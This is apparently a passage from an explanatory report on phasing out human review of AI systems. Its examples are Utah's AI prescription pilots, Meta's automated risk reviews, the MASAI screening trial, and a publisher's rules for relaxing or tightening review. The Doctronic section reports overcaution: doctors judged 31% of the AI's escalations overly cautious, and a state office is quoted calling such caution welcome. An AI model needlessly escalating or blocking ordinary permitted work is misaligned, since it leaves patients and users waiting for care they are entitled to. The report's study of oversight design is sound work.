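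- **A new model or version.** *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same software for reading mammograms. The older one gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A clinic that sends only top-scoring scans to a second radiologist would send different scans after the update, even if it left the rule alone.
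- **A new prompt.** An instruction to make profiles livelier may produce more claims about motives.
- **A new data source.** A newspaper archive contains more allegations than company filings do.
- **A new market.** German newspapers often shorten a suspect's surname to an initial, which makes it easier for the AI to name the wrong person.
- **A new law or supplier policy.** When Utah let the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments by AI, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allowed the state to demand an amendment if the law changed. If the parties can't agree on one, the trial ends.
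- **New reviewers or instructions.** ACEDS lists both among the reasons why a document review can find fewer relevant documents than its elusion test suggests.

How much the publisher retests should depend on what changed. The publisher can run the 200 test accusations from before launch through the detector after every change, and once a week in case a supplier has changed something without notice. A new drafting model needs more testing, such as running it alongside the old one for two weeks and comparing the two in the same way the publisher compared the AI with its editors before launch.

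### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has published unusually detailed plans for reducing human review in stages. Its AI office can suspend certain licensing rules for a company during a 12-month trial. Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there in January 2026. Legion has an agreement to renew psychiatric medication, and Nolla Health began prescribing in October.

The table draws on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a fact sheet on Legion from the Utah Department of Commerce, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A "hard stop" is a condition that requires referring the patient to a clinician.

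| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Start or renew eight acne creams and gels |
| A doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
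| After that | 5–10% a month | A random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark | None in the agreement | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Some exclusions apply at every stage. Doctronic's AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. It must escalate if the information conflicts, for instance if a national prescription database shows a newer dose than the patient's bottle. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. Legion's AI must also stop if a patient is pregnant, has suicidal thoughts or shows signs of mania.

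The middle stage is the best feature of these plans. The patient no longer waits for a doctor, but a doctor still reads every case, so the state can see what the AI does on its own before it reduces the share of cases that doctors review. The publisher could copy this by posting one category of statement on its website immediately and having an editor read every such statement the next morning. It would first have to delay the overnight feed to its clients.

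Whether Doctronic's early results pass depends on both the pass mark and the measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Under Nolla's 95% mark, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. Under Legion's mark, it would fail on both. If the state chose the measure after seeing these figures, it could in effect decide whether Doctronic passed.

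The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office had already called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning would also make the system different from the one the doctors reviewed. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count of patients after one.

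The doctors who produced these figures work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal and it could change or cancel the trial if safety fell short, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state later removed two drugs from the list. For Nolla's pilot, the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews, which makes the evidence from them more independent.

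### Could these samples reveal a rare harm?

If none of Nolla's first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That upper limit would fall to about 0.6% after 500 patients without serious harm, and to about 0.24% after Doctronic's 1,250. If one renewal in 2,000 caused serious harm, Doctronic would more likely than not see no case among 1,250 patients.

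That may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus. But Doctronic's original list included apixaban, a blood thinner, and a missed interaction with it could cause severe bleeding. Doctronic's first 250 patients would also average fewer than two for each drug on the list. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes a stricter rule of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require over 2,000 reviews before the AI acted alone. Reviewing more cases for longer is also risky, because a patient who runs out of apixaban while waiting for a doctor may have a stroke.

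An AI can also reach Nolla's pass mark by luck. With 100 cases, 95% agreement allows up to five disagreements, so an AI that doctors would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in 17.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is less strict than it sounds if few patients have one. If only five of the first 100 patients do, an AI that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of hard stops in the long run. As with rare accusations, testers should write several hundred invented patients with a hard stop and check whether the AI catches them. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentions more than 10,000 earlier test cases. Those could show how reliably the AI catches hard stops if enough of them involved one.

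Agreement between an AI and a doctor can also overstate safety. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might approve the same mistake. The company therefore also has to report complaints and any harm it learns of. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents, but this is weak evidence about rare incidents because the pilot had so few patients.

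Once reviewers check only 10% of prescriptions each month, a single bad prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. The sample can reveal a general decline in quality, but hard stops, pharmacists and patients have to catch individual mistakes.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta is a less open example. Its reviewers used to assess whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or help falsehoods spread, and a product team couldn't launch without their approval. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch.

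Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for novel or complex issues. It also said it audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. But according to NPR, the documents showed Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The two accounts are compatible if most product changes are trivial, such as a new button colour. A large company may well make nine harmless changes for every risky one, and its experts shouldn't spend time on the harmless ones. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the people who answer it want to launch the change. If a team describes a feature that suggests strangers to teenagers as "improved recommendations", the software may rate it low-risk.

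An audit can find such cases only if the auditor opens the product instead of rereading the answers. It should also sample heavily from features that involve children, whatever rating they received. NPR's report contained no figures on how many decisions Meta audits or reverses, so outsiders can't judge the reply. Utah publishes the number of cases at each stage, so critics can find the flaws in its plans.

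### A randomised trial of routing by risk score

The strongest evidence that an organisation can safely reduce review comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

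Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with the AI software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cites an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the rates were 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

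Some tumours never cause harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These are the closest medical equivalent of a missed escalation, and counting them meant waiting about two years. The rate was 12% lower in the group with software. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether the new method was at least acceptably close to the old one, and it met that standard.

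MASAI doesn't show that a hospital can let software clear scans alone, because a person still read every scan. The score determined only whether a second person read it too. In the comparison of software versions, the older version used in MASAI scored about 13% of screen-detected cancers below 10. If no radiologist had read the lower-scoring scans, many of those women would have been told their scans were clear. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the routing from the benefit of the decision support.

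If the publisher wanted two editors to read its accusations, the trial would directly support sending all 200 to one editor and only the riskiest to a second. It gives much weaker support for releasing low-scoring accusations unread.

### Conditions fixed in advance

Before it sees the results, an organisation should write down when it will relax, tighten or suspend a trigger. Otherwise a manager with a long queue can pick a favourable number, such as the 97% in Doctronic's case, to justify relaxing it. GitLab recommends that an agent meet a numerical standard, measured over enough cases, before it moves to the next level of autonomy.

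The table gives one possible set of conditions under which the publisher could stop reviewing statements of exact shareholdings, such as "Aldmoor Group held 48% of Tarn Freight on 31 December".

| Change | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Relax | 600 such statements in a row without an error, and no new model, source or law in that time | The system publishes them at once, and an editor reads all of them the next morning for two months |
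| Tighten | Three or more errors in a month's sample of 75 released relationships | Editors review every relationship of the affected kind before publication |
| Suspend | A false accusation goes out unread, or a test statement gets past the gate | The system holds every statement of that kind until the owner has found and fixed the cause |

The 600 clean statements match the 99.5% threshold for ownership claims, and collecting them at 200 a month would take three months. The condition for tightening, three or more errors in a monthly sample of 75, balances false alarms against missed problems. If 1% of released relationships are wrong, the condition has only about a 4% chance of being met in a given month. If 4% are wrong, the chance is 58% in the first month and 82% within two. The stratified audit above found three errors, so the publisher would now have to tighten.

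Relaxing a trigger should require more evidence than tightening one, because unnecessary review only takes up some of the publisher's editing time, while lifting review too soon may damage somebody's reputation. The owner should therefore be free to tighten a trigger at any time on suspicion alone, but not to relax one before that evidence is in.

If this were the only principle, though, the list would grow after every incident and never shrink. GitLab suggests that once an agent has met the standard, reviewers should regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't yet increased. The publisher can sensibly ask this about founding years but shouldn't ask it about accusations, because it could never collect enough clean cases to answer.

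*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without using evidence from one class to justify more authority in another, and keeping a permanent minimum of approvals. A year of accurate claims about addresses therefore doesn't justify ending review of claims about ownership.

### Can people take the work back?

Suspending a trigger's automated route works only if people can still do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier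 workload may explain some of the fall. The result is still a warning, because these doctors used the AI only as an assistant and kept doing the examinations themselves.

Editors who only approve drafts may lose their research skills. Finding a company's real owner, for example, requires knowing which register to search and which footnote to distrust, and an editor who always receives a finished sentence rarely practises these judgements. Airlines have the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

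The publisher could have its editors write five profiles a month without seeing the AI's version. At three hours each, that costs $540. The exercise also keeps the measure of the editors' own error rate up to date. The profiles should include difficult companies, since practice on easy ones won't prepare editors for a disputed takeover.

Even skilled reviewers can't replace the AI if there are too few of them. The publisher's two editors have about 240 hours a month for careful work, and writing all 10,000 statements by hand at three minutes each would take 500 hours. If the publisher had to switch off its AI, it could produce fewer than half of its usual statements, so it should decide beforehand which profiles it would stop updating. Meta may face this problem on a larger scale. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company was cutting staff who reviewed product risks, as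 automated checks replaced manual ones. If the automated checks turned out to be unreliable, Meta would have to find new reviewers while its product teams waited to launch.
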